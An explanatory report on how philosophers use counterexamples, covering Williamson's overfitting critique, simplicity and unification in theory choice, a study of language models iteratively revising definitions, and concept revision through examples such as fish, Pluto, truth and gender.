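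He thinks we go wrong because we rely on a *heuristic*, a quick method that usually works but sometimes misleads. When we hear a claim about what something essentially is, we reject the whole claim if it mentions anything irrelevant to the question "What is it?" The number 9 seems irrelevant to what 8 is, so we reject the claim about 9 − 1, though it is true. The set seems irrelevant to what Socrates is, so we would reject the claim that he essentially belongs to it whether or not it was true.

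Williamson also has an example closer to Fine's, which uses an operation that takes any set with one member and returns that member. Applied to the set containing only Socrates, it returns Socrates. "It is essential to Socrates that he is the result of applying this operation to his set" sounds false, because it mentions the set. But if we use "the result of applying this operation to his set" just to stand for Socrates, as mathematicians use "7 + 1" to stand for 8, the sentence is trivially true, because it is essential to Socrates that he is Socrates.

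Explanations with "because" can mislead us in the same way. It sounds right to say that a square with 17-meter sides has an area of 289 square meters because 17² = 289, but wrong to say that it has this area because 17² = 17². Yet 17² is 289, so Williamson holds that the second explanation is as true as the first, only less helpful. If he is right, Socrates' argument against Euthyphro is open to suspicion too, because it depends on which "because" claims sound true.

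Williamson thinks that philosophers who distinguish between necessarily equivalent claims are often *overfitting*, or complicating their theories to fit errors in the data. He argues that we shouldn't trust Fine's judgment about Socrates because the method behind it gives demonstrably false results in similar cases, though he doesn't claim to have proved the judgment false.

### Replies to Williamson

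In the arithmetic case, we know that 7 + 1 and 9 − 1 are the same number, but we don't know that being Socrates and belonging to a certain set are the same property, or that being pious and being god-loved are. Williamson accepts that arithmetic gives us stronger grounds for overruling our judgments than any theory about such properties does. So his examples give us a reason to be careful with Fine's judgment, but not much reason to think it false.

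Williamson's explanation of the error also leaves two asymmetries unexplained. According to the check, 7 is relevant to what 8 is, but 9 isn't. Likewise, Socrates is relevant to what the set is, but the set isn't relevant to what Socrates is. Williamson says there is surely more to say about these asymmetries, but that he doesn't need to say it. Fine had already considered adding a relevance requirement to the popular account of essence. He objected that nobody could explain why Socrates is relevant to the set, and not the other way round, without relying on the idea of essence that the account was supposed to explain. If Fine is right, the check may go wrong when stray words trigger it but still reflect something real about sets and their members.

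Fine also has a theory meant to make such distinctions precise, which Williamson discusses in *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*. It assigns to each sentence the states of the world that would make it true, so different states can make two sentences true even when those sentences are true in all the same possible cases. One version also separately assigns the states that would make each sentence false. Williamson complains that this gives theorists too much freedom to fit whatever judgments they have.

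Fine answers that the theory can instead use a single relation of *exclusion* between states, where one state excludes another if they can't both hold. The world fixes which states exclude which, as it fixes the speed of light, so theorists aren't free to adjust the relation. Williamson replies that they can still adjust their guesses about it. Fine adds that Williamson's framework is the special case of his own in which the states are whole possible worlds. In response, Williamson compares Fine to a biologist who believes that every living thing has a "life force". Ordinary biology might be the special case of that biologist's theory in which all life forces are zero, but ordinary biologists can still object to life forces.

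That comparison is partly fair, but biologists reject life forces because they can explain living things without them. The dispute here is over whether we can do without the distinction between "pious because god-loved" and "god-loved because pious." A philosopher can also accept that distinction while rejecting the one between being 7 + 1 and being 9 − 1.

Some philosophers doubt more generally that good explanations are a guide to truth at all. Van Fraassen, who raised the bad-lot objection, holds that a theory's explanatory power makes it more useful but gives us no reason to believe it. If he is right, we can't use explanatory power to choose between two analyses that fit every case. But we can't use the cases to choose between them either, so his view gives us no reason to think that surviving counterexamples shows which one is correct.

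Williamson's objection threatens the argument more directly. If necessarily coextensive analyses never differ in what they claim about the world, then an analysis that fits every possible case must be correct, and the argument's fourth premise is false. The conclusion would still follow from the other premises, because no actual search covers every case. Even on Williamson's view, one true explanation can be more helpful than another, and we can't tell which is more helpful from the refutational signal.

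## Simplicity and unification as grounds for choosing between survivors

This report has mostly assumed so far that verdicts on counterexamples are correct. Some are mistaken, which changes how strongly surviving counterexamples supports an analysis. Suppose philosophers have given 40 verdicts about who knows what, each with a 95% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.95^40, or about 13%, and on average two are wrong. The correct analysis of knowledge would conflict with any wrong verdicts, so anyone who trusted all 40 would think it refuted if even one were wrong. An analysis that matches all 40 verdicts probably matches at least one mistake.

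A correct analysis always survives if people judge every case correctly, but if they make mistakes, it may be rejected and all the survivors may be wrong. Theorists then need a reason to choose an analysis besides its agreement with people's judgments, and they usually look for simplicity, or for unification, which means explaining many things in the same way. Simplicity can also help them choose between analyses that agree on every possible case. For example, it counts against adding "and triangles have three sides" to a definition of "bachelor".

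### How repairs pile up

A standard way to repair an analysis such as "a game is an activity people do for fun" is to add a condition with "and" if it wrongly includes a case, or an alternative with "or" if it wrongly excludes one.

| Case | Problem | Definition after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Singing in the shower | Wrongly included | An activity with rules that people do for fun |
| Professional poker | Wrongly excluded | An activity with rules that people do for fun or for money |
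| Auditing a company's accounts | Wrongly included | An activity with rules that people do for fun or for money, and that somebody wins |
| Ring-around-the-rosie | Wrongly excluded | An activity with rules that people do for fun or for money, and that somebody wins or that involves a song |

Each repair deals with the case that prompted it, but a professional choir satisfies the last definition. *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* (Williamson 2023) describes the same problem in philosophers' attempts to analyze words like "know" and "cause", where loosening or tightening an analysis in one place often made it too loose or too tight in another. Williamson compares these repairs to epicycles, the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to the planets' orbits whenever an observation didn't fit.

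### Overfitting

Williamson's diagnosis is again overfitting, or fitting a theory to the errors in the data. He explains it with graphs. If someone has measured y at n different values of x, there is always an equation of the form

y = a₁xⁿ⁻¹ + a₂xⁿ⁻² + … + aₙ

whose curve goes exactly through all n points. It has n adjustable numbers, or *degrees of freedom*, and the theorist can set them to fit any measurements at all, right or wrong.

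Suppose the truth is y = x. Someone takes five measurements and gets one wrong, reading 3 instead of 2 when x is 2. The curve through all five points is y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 3)(x − 4)/4. The table compares this curve with the straight line closest to the points.

| x | True y | Measured y | Curve through every point | Best straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
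| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 5 | not measured | 15 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 6 | not measured | 51 | 6.2 |

The curve fits the data perfectly but predicts badly because of one bad reading, while the line predicts well despite missing every measurement. The line's errors also suggest which reading to distrust, since it misses the bad one by 0.8 and the others by only 0.2. The curve has no errors to compare in this way. If new measurements at 5 and 6 refute it, the theorist can always find another curve that goes through all seven points, including the bad one.

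In philosophy, a new case is like a new measurement, and the extra clauses are roughly like the adjustable numbers. If a theorist patches an analysis until it fits whatever verdicts people give, its fitting all 40 is no sign that the verdicts were right, so it has at most a 13% chance of being correct. A short analysis that fit all 40 without any patching would deserve more trust, because it would be an odd coincidence for it to match several independent mistakes. Its success would therefore suggest that not many of the verdicts were mistaken.

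Dropping a theory after a single counterexample is also risky because one mistaken verdict can lead a whole community to throw out a correct theory and never go back to it. Williamson calls this method *error-fragile*, a term he takes from Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg. Scientists often treat an awkward result as an anomaly until someone finds a theory that explains it along with everything else. Taking more care over verdicts probably wouldn't help philosophers much, since they have been thinking about the standard cases for decades. If the mistake comes from a quick method of judging that everyone shares, a careful person may apply the same faulty method more carefully. Williamson (2023), in *Heuristics*, calls the apparent counterexamples this produces "fool's counterexamples", after fool's gold.

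Williamson thinks attempts to analyze knowledge show the usual symptoms of overfitting. The analyses got longer, kept failing on new cases, and didn't converge. They also became hard to use. Working out whether a late analysis applies to a story is like applying a complicated law to a client's situation, yet ordinary people constantly decide who knows what without effort. It would be strange if they were using such an analysis without realizing it. Williamson suspects that there is no right analysis of knowledge, rather than that philosophers rejected the right one because of a bad verdict.

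### The Counterexample Game

Drucker and Mahowald studied what happens when language models repeatedly revise a definition to handle counterexamples. They chose 20 concepts, ten nouns and ten verbs, and Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a short definition of each. The definition of a friend, for example, was "a person you like who also likes you". A model produced a counterexample, another copy of that model or a different model revised the definition, and the cycle repeated. The instructions prohibited revisions that changed the subject, made the definition trivial or merely listed exceptions.

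In one version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took the steps in random order for 50 rounds, with six chains per concept and 6,000 rounds in all. In the other version, Claude Opus 4.5 did both jobs for ten rounds, again with six chains per concept. Opus 4.5 also judged which counterexamples were valid and rated the mixed-model chains' definitions from 1 to 5 for accuracy and conciseness.

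Over 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, and its conciseness rating fell from 4.9 to 1.7. Its accuracy rating rose a little in the first two rounds and then stayed flat. The share of counterexamples that were valid fell from 48% to 9%. In the chains that Opus 4.5 ran alone, that share fell from 69% for the first counterexample to between 17% and 30% for the last five. Letting the models see the earlier rounds made almost no difference.

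The definitions in these chains became harder to refute, but the judge didn't think they got more accurate after the second round. Nearly half of the attacks succeeded at the start and fewer than a tenth at the end, so someone who saw only these results would have thought the definitions were steadily improving. The attacks may have failed more often because a long list of clauses is hard for an attacker to keep in view.

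Many of the repairs also answered problems that didn't exist. Across the mixed chains, the model judge accepted only 21% of the counterexamples it assessed, so roughly four repairs in five overfitted the definition almost literally, responding to a case that it already handled or that made no clear point. Human raters accepted only about half as many counterexamples as the model when they judged the same ones. In 96 of the 108 disagreements between an individual rater and the model, the model had accepted a counterexample that the human rejected. One was children's make-believe with no fixed rules, offered against a definition of a game. Four of the five raters said that this isn't a game. The model classified it as one, citing the opinions of developmental psychologists and game theorists.

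Some definitions repeatedly gained and lost the same requirement. In a typical ten-round chain, the requirement that an expert must understand principles, rather than just know a lot, came and went about four times. Valid counterexamples were also much easier to find for some concepts than for others. In the Opus chains, 55% of the counterexamples to definitions of "neighbor" were valid, compared with 12% for "mistake".

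The experiment has limits. Drucker and Mahowald prompted the models but didn't train them, and a model trained with a penalty for each refutation might behave differently. The accuracy ratings come from a model, and the human raters judged only counterexamples, not definitions. Stronger models have also come out since. Nobody has had people play the game for 50 rounds, so we don't know whether they would do better. Drucker and Mahowald believe that human philosophers do improve their analyses over long periods, and mention the work on causation. Williamson would probably say that the human record looks much like the models'. He points to a 1983 book by Robert Shope that shows analyses of knowledge growing more complicated over a decade.

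### Keeping a simple theory despite the counterexamples

If verdicts can be wrong and repairs can make things worse, philosophers could sometimes keep the simple analysis and reject the verdict. Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, suggests they might do this with the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. He agrees that Smith, in Gettier's story, doesn't seem to know about the coins. But he points out that philosophers treat ethics differently. Utilitarianism has many implications that seem wrong, and these count against it, but few people think any one of them refutes it.

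Weatherson judges a theory by four criteria, and the number of counterexamples is only one of them. A counterexample does less damage if our opinion about it is weak, if the case is fantastic, or if we can explain why people would get it wrong. The theory's general consequences must also be acceptable. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose, might match our judgments about which decisions are good better than the standard theory does. But it makes the best decision depend on how someone describes the options, which an account of good decisions should not do. A theory should also pick out something significant, which is why we no longer count whales as fish, and it should be simple.

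His best example comes from Gilbert Ryle, who thought that scratching your head is neither voluntary nor involuntary, because it sounds odd to call it either. Paul Grice argued that it sounds odd because people normally call an act voluntary only when there is some reason to bring the matter up, such as a suspicion that the act was wrong. On this view, "She scratched her head voluntarily" is true but strange to say. Grice's view conflicts with a common intuition, but it's simpler than Ryle's, and it explains the intuition using facts about conversation that we have to accept anyway.

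Justified true belief does badly on counterexamples, but Weatherson thinks it may beat its rivals on the other three criteria. One objection is that anyone who says that Smith knows must be giving "know" a new meaning. Weatherson answers with the philosopher David Lewis's theory of meaning. On this theory, a word stands for the property that best combines fitting the way people use the word with being *natural*, or marking a real similarity between things. People who once said that whales are fish were wrong about whales, rather than using "fish" for some other category that included them. In the same way, everyone could be wrong about Smith. Weatherson also takes the failure to find a better analysis as support, since it suggests that no other natural property is close to the way we use "know".

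Weinberg, in *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting*, is sympathetic but doubts that anyone can apply the test of naturalness. It's hard to see how we could find out whether "justified true belief" is more natural than "true belief produced by a reliable process". His own argument depends on how unreliable the verdicts are, and his motto is "more noise means simpler curves". The larger the errors we expect in the data, the less we should complicate a theory to fit a bump in them.

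Weinberg collects evidence that verdicts on Gettier-style stories are noisy. In one set of experiments, people were more willing to say that the character knows if they had just read a story about a justified false belief, or if the character had relied on a stopped clock rather than on what someone told him. In another experiment, people read that a detective "thought" a suspect was guilty. The belief was true, but not for the detective's reasons. When they filled in the missing verb from memory shortly afterwards, nearly half wrote "knew". If a character's pen disappears and a nearly identical one takes its place, people tend to say he knows he has a pen. They are much less willing to say so when something quite different makes the belief true.

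But Weinberg concludes only that knowledge may still be justified true belief. In almost every study, most people still deny that the character knows. Other researchers also failed to replicate his early finding that verdicts vary between cultures.

A calculation shows how his motto works. Suppose a theorist thinks justified true belief is four times as probable as its patched rival because it is much simpler, and then a verdict goes against it. If verdicts of this kind are right 95% of the time, the odds change from 4 to 1 in its favor to 4 to 19, and its probability falls from 0.8 to 0.17. If they are right only 70% of the time, the odds become 12 to 7, and its probability falls to 0.63, so it is still more probable than its rival.

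The weak point is the number four, which I made up. Statisticians have formulas for trading fit against simplicity, but Weinberg admits that philosophers have nothing similar. Without one, it's hard to know how much fit to give up for a simpler analysis. "Knowledge is true belief" is simpler than "knowledge is justified true belief", and at least one philosopher has defended it, but it counts lucky guesses as knowledge.

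### Is justified true belief simple?

Williamson has as much reason as anyone to welcome a defense of a simple theory against awkward verdicts, but he rejects the defense that a quick method of judging misleads us about Gettier's cases. He says a convincing version would have to identify the method, give independent evidence that people use it, and show that it gives the answer "doesn't know" in those cases. It would also have to explain why "know" stands for justified true belief and not for whatever the method detects. He doesn't know of any promising attempt.

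He also thinks that justified true belief was already a product of overfitting before later philosophers revised it. We often explain what animals and small children do by what they know, such as where the food is. It seems out of place to ask whether they are justified, since they aren't responsible for their beliefs in the way adults are. Knowing seems to be the more basic idea, and justified true belief seems to be a mixture of largely unrelated things.

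Some formal models make the point more exact. In them, anyone who is justified in believing J is also justified in believing "T or J", for any T. If T is true and J is a justified belief, even a false one, then "T or J" is true because of T and justified because of J, so the analysis counts it as knowledge. Conversely, any justified true belief P is equivalent to "P or P", where P is both the truth and the justified belief. So in these models, what a person knows, according to the analysis, is exactly what is equivalent to "T or J" for some truth T and some justified belief J, and T and J need not be connected. Gettier's other story shows how odd this is. Smith has good evidence for the false claim that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a city at random and concludes that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. By luck, Brown is in Barcelona, so the analysis implies that Smith knows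 his conclusion.

Peter Klein made a similar objection to Weatherson in conversation. He argued that there are two quite different ways to have a justified true belief. In one, the belief is justified partly because it's true, and in the other it's a coincidence that the belief is both. If he is right, the analysis groups together two kinds of thing, much as "fish" once grouped whales with cod. Weatherson finds this persuasive at first sight, and says that it's how philosophers should use counterexamples. Klein uses Smith's case to argue that the analysis's conditions don't mark out a natural category, rather than just reporting that the analysis gets the case wrong. Weatherson adds that few of the counterexamples in the literature could be used in this way.

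### Unification

A theory can therefore be short without being unified. The philosopher Philip Kitcher made unification central to his account of scientific explanation. He held that we understand the world better when we can derive many different facts using the same few patterns of argument, because we then have fewer kinds of fact to accept without explanation. Newton's physics is a standard illustration, since the same laws and sort of calculation apply to a falling apple, the moon's orbit and the tides.

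For a theory of knowledge, this means looking at what it implies besides verdicts about who knows. Suppose a woman has one of a million lottery tickets. The draw has taken place, but she hasn't heard the result. She has almost certainly lost, but most people feel that she doesn't know it yet. It also seems wrong for a friend to tell her flatly "You lost", and foolish of her to throw the ticket away. She also can't use the fact that she lost as evidence that somebody else won. All of this changes at once when she reads the winning number in the newspaper.

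One explanation is that knowledge is what a person needs to assert something, act on it or use it as evidence. Williamson has long defended the links with assertion and evidence. He holds that anything we know is part of our evidence and that we should assert only what we know. On this approach, a single fact about the woman, that she doesn't know she has lost, explains all the others.

The link with action also counts against justified true belief. Smith believes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. He will drop this belief when he hears that he got the job himself, because he doesn't know how many coins he is carrying. Someone who had counted the coins in Smith's pocket would keep it. Putting Smith and this other person in different categories helps us predict how long people will go on acting on their beliefs, but justified true belief puts them in the same one.

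Unification can be evidence that a theory is true, and not just a convenience, because a unified theory can explain agreement that would otherwise be a coincidence. *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice* (Lange 2022) takes an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, in which two students hand in papers that match word for word. The match is easy to explain if they worked together, but an astonishing coincidence if they worked separately. Likewise, if one status governs assertion, action and evidence, we should expect all three to change together when the woman reads the newspaper. Suppose instead that each has its own requirement, and that the requirements for action and evidence each had an independent one in five chance of matching the one for assertion. The chance of all three matching would then be 1 in 25, so finding that they do match favors the unified theory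 by a factor of 25.

Lange points out a difficulty with this reasoning. Someone could propose a rival theory on which there are three separate requirements *and* they always coincide. This predicts the facts as well as the unified theory does, so the factor of 25 disappears. We would have to say that the rival was less probable to begin with. Lange therefore adds another reason, which is that scientists have often found a common explanation for the same effect in apparently different systems. Physicists explained the current in a coil differently depending on whether the coil or the magnet was moving, until Einstein gave one explanation for both. Discoveries like this are some evidence that other striking similarities have a common explanation too. It is unclear how far that evidence carries over from electric currents to rules about assertion.

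The facts may also be less uniform than a unified theory requires. A nurse may know a patient's blood type and still have a duty to check it before a transfusion, so knowing something isn't always enough to justify acting on it. If there are many exceptions like this, the unified theory will need repairs of its own. Lange notes that Kitcher himself later gave up the idea that a single general account could cover all scientific explanation.

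Linking knowledge to assertion, action and evidence also doesn't break it down into parts. Weatherson observes that a connection with assertion could show how knowledge is related to other things even if nobody could state the conditions for knowledge in simpler terms. The most unified theory of knowledge might therefore not be an analysis. In that case, the best theory would never be among the analyses that survive counterexamples.

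### Measuring simplicity

Counting conditions is a poor way to measure simplicity, since the number depends on the vocabulary. If English had a single word for "justified and not resting on any false step", the repair that Gettier's story suggests would be as short as the original analysis. Counting the adjustable parameters in an equation can mislead too. Two parameters such as 0.12 and 0.34 can be combined into one, 0.1324, by alternating their digits, and a similar method can reduce any number of parameters to one. Williamson also mentions that a wave has only three parameters, fewer than a cubic curve, but a wave with its peaks close enough together can fit all sorts of data. Scientists would still prefer the cubic unless they had reason to expect waves. He concludes that counting is a rough guide to something subtler, which people learn to recognize by working in a field.

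"Simple" also has at least two meanings. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, distinguish a model with few parts from a model that can fit few patterns of data. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, has many parts, but its predictions are so precise that it can fit very few patterns of data.

A long definition of a game has more parts than a short one, but just as many verdicts would refute it, so it is no more flexible once written down. The flexibility comes from the theorist's willingness to add another clause after every counterexample. We therefore can't always tell that an analysis is overfitted by reading it. We also need to know how its author arrived at it and what they would have said if the verdicts had been different.

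Recent work on AI has made the warning against complexity less clear-cut. Many very large models predict well despite having far more adjustable numbers than the curves in Williamson's example. Dubova and colleagues describe an experiment with points taken from a cubic curve. A polynomial of degree 20 predicted badly, as expected, but one of degree 1,000 did well. The blog post *Biting Bullets* reports Williamson's answer, which is roughly that philosophers usually want understanding, and that nobody gets much of that from a black box with trillions of adjustable numbers. Dubova and colleagues' own explanation may offer a better answer. The usual methods of fitting such models seem to steer them toward smooth curves, even when smoothness isn't an explicit requirement. If that's right, a preference for something like simplicity still explains the good predictions, but counting parts doesn't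 detect it. A philosopher who adds a clause after each counterexample has no such method to steer the result.

### Does simplicity point to the truth?

Some philosophers accept that scientists should value simplicity but deny that this helps philosophy. Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, examines four accounts of why simplicity matters in science. He finds that none extends naturally to two well-known philosophical arguments from simplicity, that everything is physical and that there are no abstract objects. Bradley (2017), in *Philosophers should prefer simpler theories*, replies that the scientific reasons do carry over. Lange thinks that Huemer chose his examples too narrowly, since both concern what exists. He argues that simplicity can count for something in analyses of knowledge, which try to state the rules of a practice. Roche (2018), in *The Perils of Parsimony*, goes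 further than Huemer and denies that simpler theories are more probable even when everything else is equal.

*Parsimony and Overfitting* (McIntyre 2026) raises the most serious doubt about using simplicity to choose between analyses. Simple theories do well in science because they don't fit random errors. But McIntyre argues that when philosophers' intuitions are wrong, they are usually wrong in a regular way, and simplicity doesn't protect against that. Suppose the instrument in the earlier example had read 1 too high every time. The measurements would lie exactly on the line y = x + 1, which is as simple as the true line but wrong at every point.

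This is awkward for Williamson, because he too thinks that the dangerous errors come from methods of judging that everyone shares. Weinberg's evidence helps a little, because the order in which people read two stories affects their verdicts when it should not, and this effect looks more like random error than a shared bias. But Weinberg also finds that, despite this variation, people consistently tend to deny knowledge, and a defender of justified true belief has to explain that tendency away.

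We might still detect a bias that affects only a few cases by comparing the data with a simple theory. If the instrument always sticks at 3 when x is 2, the straight line will miss that reading however often someone repeats it. But the measurements alone don't show whether the instrument sticks or the true curve has a bump there. We would call the reading an error only if we already had some reason to expect a straight line, and McIntyre thinks that science gives only weak support for expecting the truth to be simple when random error isn't the problem. For knowledge, the question is whether our judgments about Gettier's cases are mistaken or the theory that knowledge is justified true belief is false.

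We can find out whether an intuition is mistaken by examining what produces it. Grice rejected Ryle's intuition about head-scratching because he could explain why people would have it even if it were false, not just because it complicated the theory of voluntary action. His explanation used facts about conversation that anyone can check in other settings. Nobody has yet given such an explanation for the intuition that Smith doesn't know.

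## Revising a concept instead of analyzing it

A definition can conflict with a verdict even when nobody is mistaken about how people use the word. Suppose a few centuries ago a naturalist defined a fish as an animal that lives in water and has a backbone, fins and gills. Whales have no gills, but people then called them fish, so a critic could have offered the whale as a counterexample. The critic would have been right about the usage, but biologists were still right to adopt a definition of this kind and stop calling whales fish.

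The counterexample shows only that these three claims can't all be true:

- A fish is an animal that lives in water and has a backbone, fins and gills.
- Whales don't have gills.
- Whales are fish.

Someone who wants to describe the existing concept should give up the first claim, but someone who wants a good way to classify animals can instead give up the third by changing what "fish" applies to. Both face the same conflict, so the conflict doesn't determine whether to change the definition or the concept.

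### Carnap's four requirements

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the word *explication* for replacing a vague or defective concept with a more exact and useful one. In 1950 he listed four requirements for the new concept. One of his examples is replacing "warmer", a matter of how things feel, with temperature. Pinder (2018) goes through this example in detail in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*.

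| Requirement | What it asks for | Temperature | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | People can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one | Things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature | Cod, salmon and sharks are still fish |
| Exactness | Explicit rules tie the concept to other well-understood ones | Thermometers settle disputes | Anatomists can check for gills |
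| Fruitfulness | The concept appears in many general laws | The gas laws use it | Fish share a way of breathing and much of their anatomy |
| Simplicity | The definition and the laws are as simple as the other requirements allow | One number describes each object | A few features are enough |

Carnap gave simplicity the least weight, and philosophers usually read him as caring most about fruitfulness. Mammals breathe air, have warm blood and nurse their young, so a biologist who classes whales as mammals can predict a good deal about a newly discovered whale before examining it. Classing it as a fish would wrongly suggest that it has gills.

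The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* points out that Carnap allowed an explication to change even clear applications of the old concept when this helped with the requirements other than similarity. Excluding whales therefore doesn't refute the new definition of "fish". But it does count against the definition by making it less similar to the old concept, and enough such differences would justify rejecting it. If the definition had also excluded cod and salmon, people could no longer have used it for most of what they used to call fish.

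Weatherson would say that people who called whales fish were wrong all along, whereas Carnap can say that they were right about the old concept. On both views, whales don't refute the definition. It may still fail for other reasons. Biologists who classify animals by ancestry no longer treat fish as a single group, because a lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a salmon.

### What happened to Pluto

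Astronomers had no agreed definition of "planet" when they discovered Eris, an icy body beyond Neptune, in 2005. Pearson (2026) reports in *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn’t* that Eris has about a third more mass than Pluto, so it was hard to count Pluto as a planet but not Eris. The International Astronomical Union (IAU), which names celestial bodies, took up the question in Prague the next year. Schilling reports in *Planets and Dwarf Planets* that the IAU's first draft definition would have kept Pluto as a planet and added Eris, the asteroid Ceres and even Pluto's largest moon, Charon.

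The IAU's members passed a different definition, under which a planet is a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its own gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and has cleared the neighborhood around its orbit. Eight bodies qualify. Pluto fails the last condition because it shares its region with many similar objects. Another 2006 IAU resolution classified Pluto as a "dwarf planet" and as the prototype of a new category of bodies beyond Neptune. The majority intended dwarf planets not to count as planets.

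Pluto would have been an excellent counterexample to an analysis of the old concept, since textbooks had listed it as a planet for decades. It didn't count against the new definition, because the IAU's members knew about Pluto and chose to exclude it. Other cases do count against it. Jupiter shares its orbit with thousands of asteroids, so on a strict reading of "cleared" it isn't a planet either, yet it is on the IAU's own list. That objection is about exactness, and *Pluto Demoted* reports that some astronomers criticized the definition as ambiguous. Alan Stern, who led NASA's mission to Pluto, also complained that less than 5% of the world's astronomers had voted, which casts doubt on the vote's authority but not on the definition itself.

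People still disagree about which definition is more fruitful. Pluto has mountains, glaciers and a thin atmosphere, so someone who studies the geology of other worlds has reason to class it with Mars. But Pearson notes that readmitting Pluto could bring in more than 100 other bodies, perhaps including the Moon. A definition that included the Moon would match old usage for Pluto but not for the Moon.

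The official definition also covers only bodies that orbit the Sun. National Geographic's *Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago* (2026) describes a gaseous world almost as large as Jupiter that circles a brown dwarf, an object too heavy to be a planet and too light to be a star. The brown dwarf in turn circles a star. Astronomers aren't sure whether to call the gaseous world a planet or a moon. This case is a reason to want a broader definition, though it isn't a counterexample to one meant only for our solar system.

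### Concepts with inconsistent rules

Old usage was at least a possible guide to "fish" and "planet". For some concepts it may be impossible to follow, because the rules for using the concept contradict each other. The philosopher Kevin Scharp thinks that truth is like this. In a summary of his view, Scharp (2018), in *Replies to Bacon, Eklund, and Greenough on Replacing Truth*, splits the ordinary idea of truth into two rules:

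- *T-In*: from any sentence, we can infer that the sentence is true.
- *T-Out*: from the claim that a sentence is true, we can infer the sentence itself.

Both look obvious for a sentence such as "snow is white", but they lead to the *liar paradox*. Let L be the sentence "L is not true". If L is true, then by T-Out L is not true, which is a contradiction. So L is not true. But "L is not true" is L itself, so by T-In L is true, which is another contradiction.

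An analysis of truth that obeys both rules leads to this contradiction, at least in standard logic, and one that breaks either rule gives the wrong answer about L by that rule's standard. Every consistent analysis therefore faces a counterexample, and L can't help us choose among these analyses. A theorist who learned only that each attempt had failed might keep looking for one that succeeds.

Scharp would replace truth, for certain theoretical purposes, with two concepts that each keep one rule. If a sentence is *descending true*, then things are as it describes, and if things are as a sentence describes, then it is *ascending true*. Neither converse always holds. Let D be the sentence "D is not descending true". If D were descending true, then things would be as D describes, and D would not be descending true. So D is not descending true. That proves D, but no rule lets us conclude that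 D is descending true, so there is no contradiction. The two concepts agree for ordinary sentences such as "snow is white", and Scharp thinks that people can go on using "true" in most situations.

L is not a counterexample to these replacements, since Scharp designed them to do only part of what the old concept was supposed to do. A case in which they differed on a sentence about snow would still matter. Ripley (2014) raises another objection that matters, about what truth is useful for, in *Replacing Truth*, a review of Scharp's book of that name. We can endorse a whole book by saying that everything in it is true. But Scharp's book asserts that D is not descending true, which is just to assert D. A reader who called everything in the book descending true would therefore be disagreeing with it. Calling everything in it ascending true would be too weak to endorse it. Ripley adds that no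 consistent replacement could fully serve this purpose.

Ripley also doubts that truth is the concept at fault. Similar paradoxes arise without it, such as Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that aren't members of themselves. He argues that all these paradoxes share only two rules about what follows from what. One lets us use the same premise repeatedly, and the other lets us chain arguments together. Some logics without the second rule keep both T-In and T-Out, as well as every argument that standard logic counts as valid. A contradiction shows that something has to change, but it depends on several concepts, so perhaps we should revise the concept of a valid argument and leave truth alone.

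### Concepts that serve a purpose badly

A concept can also be consistent and still do harm, or fail to do what people need it for. In *Gender and Race*, Haslanger (2000) distinguishes three ways to take a question such as "What is a woman?" We could be asking what concept people have, what natural or social kind their words pick out, or what we want the concept for and which concept would serve that purpose best. Haslanger takes the question in the third way, and she wants concepts that help fight injustice.

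In the short version of her definition, someone is a woman if and only if:

- society systematically subordinates them in some respect, such as economically or legally, and
- it marks them out for this treatment by bodily features, real or imagined, that people take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction.

A man is someone whom society privileges because of features that people take as evidence of a male's role in reproduction. Races are groups that society subordinates or privileges because of features that people associate with ancestry from a particular region. By this definition, Italians and the Irish used to be races in the United States and no longer are.

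An obvious objection is that there could be a woman whom nobody subordinates. This would refute an analysis of the ordinary concept, because a counterexample only has to be possible. Haslanger accepts that there could be such females but denies that they are counterexamples, since she set out to define a category that matters politically. She hopes that one day there will be no women in her sense, though there would still be females.

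Haslanger can't dismiss every awkward case this way, and she doesn't try to. She asks whether leaving someone out conflicts with the feminist values that motivate her definition. Some critics object that it leaves out trans women whom other people don't see as female. A theory meant to fight injustice fails at that task if it ignores some of the people who suffer the injustice. Haslanger also considers a similar objection, that people need words for describing a fairer society too. She responds by defining gender more broadly than man and woman, so that there could be genders without any hierarchy.

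It is harder to judge whether a revision like this has succeeded than whether the revision of "fish" has. Biologists can check whether the animals they group together share other features. Haslanger says that the political usefulness of her definitions will depend on who uses them and where. Someone who rejects her aims also has little reason to adopt her definitions.

### Explicating knowledge

Erik Olsson has proposed that philosophers explicate knowledge instead of trying to solve the problem Gettier raised. Olsson (2017) claims in *Explicationist Epistemology and Epistemic Pluralism* that an explication of knowledge is immune to the problem. Carnap's first requirement for an explication is only that the new concept fit most of the cases where people used the old one. Cases like Smith's are rare, since Smith has to be unlucky and then lucky, and Weinberg suspects that most philosophers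 have noticed only a few in their own lives.

This gives a second chance to the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, and to *reliabilism*, the theory that knowledge is true belief produced by a method that usually produces true beliefs. If either theory counts Smith as knowing about the coins, it loses a little similarity but might make up for it in fruitfulness. For example, true beliefs from reliable methods probably last longer than lucky guesses, which is a useful generalization. The theory that knowledge is true belief benefits less, because its counterexamples are lucky guesses, which are common in multiple-choice exams.

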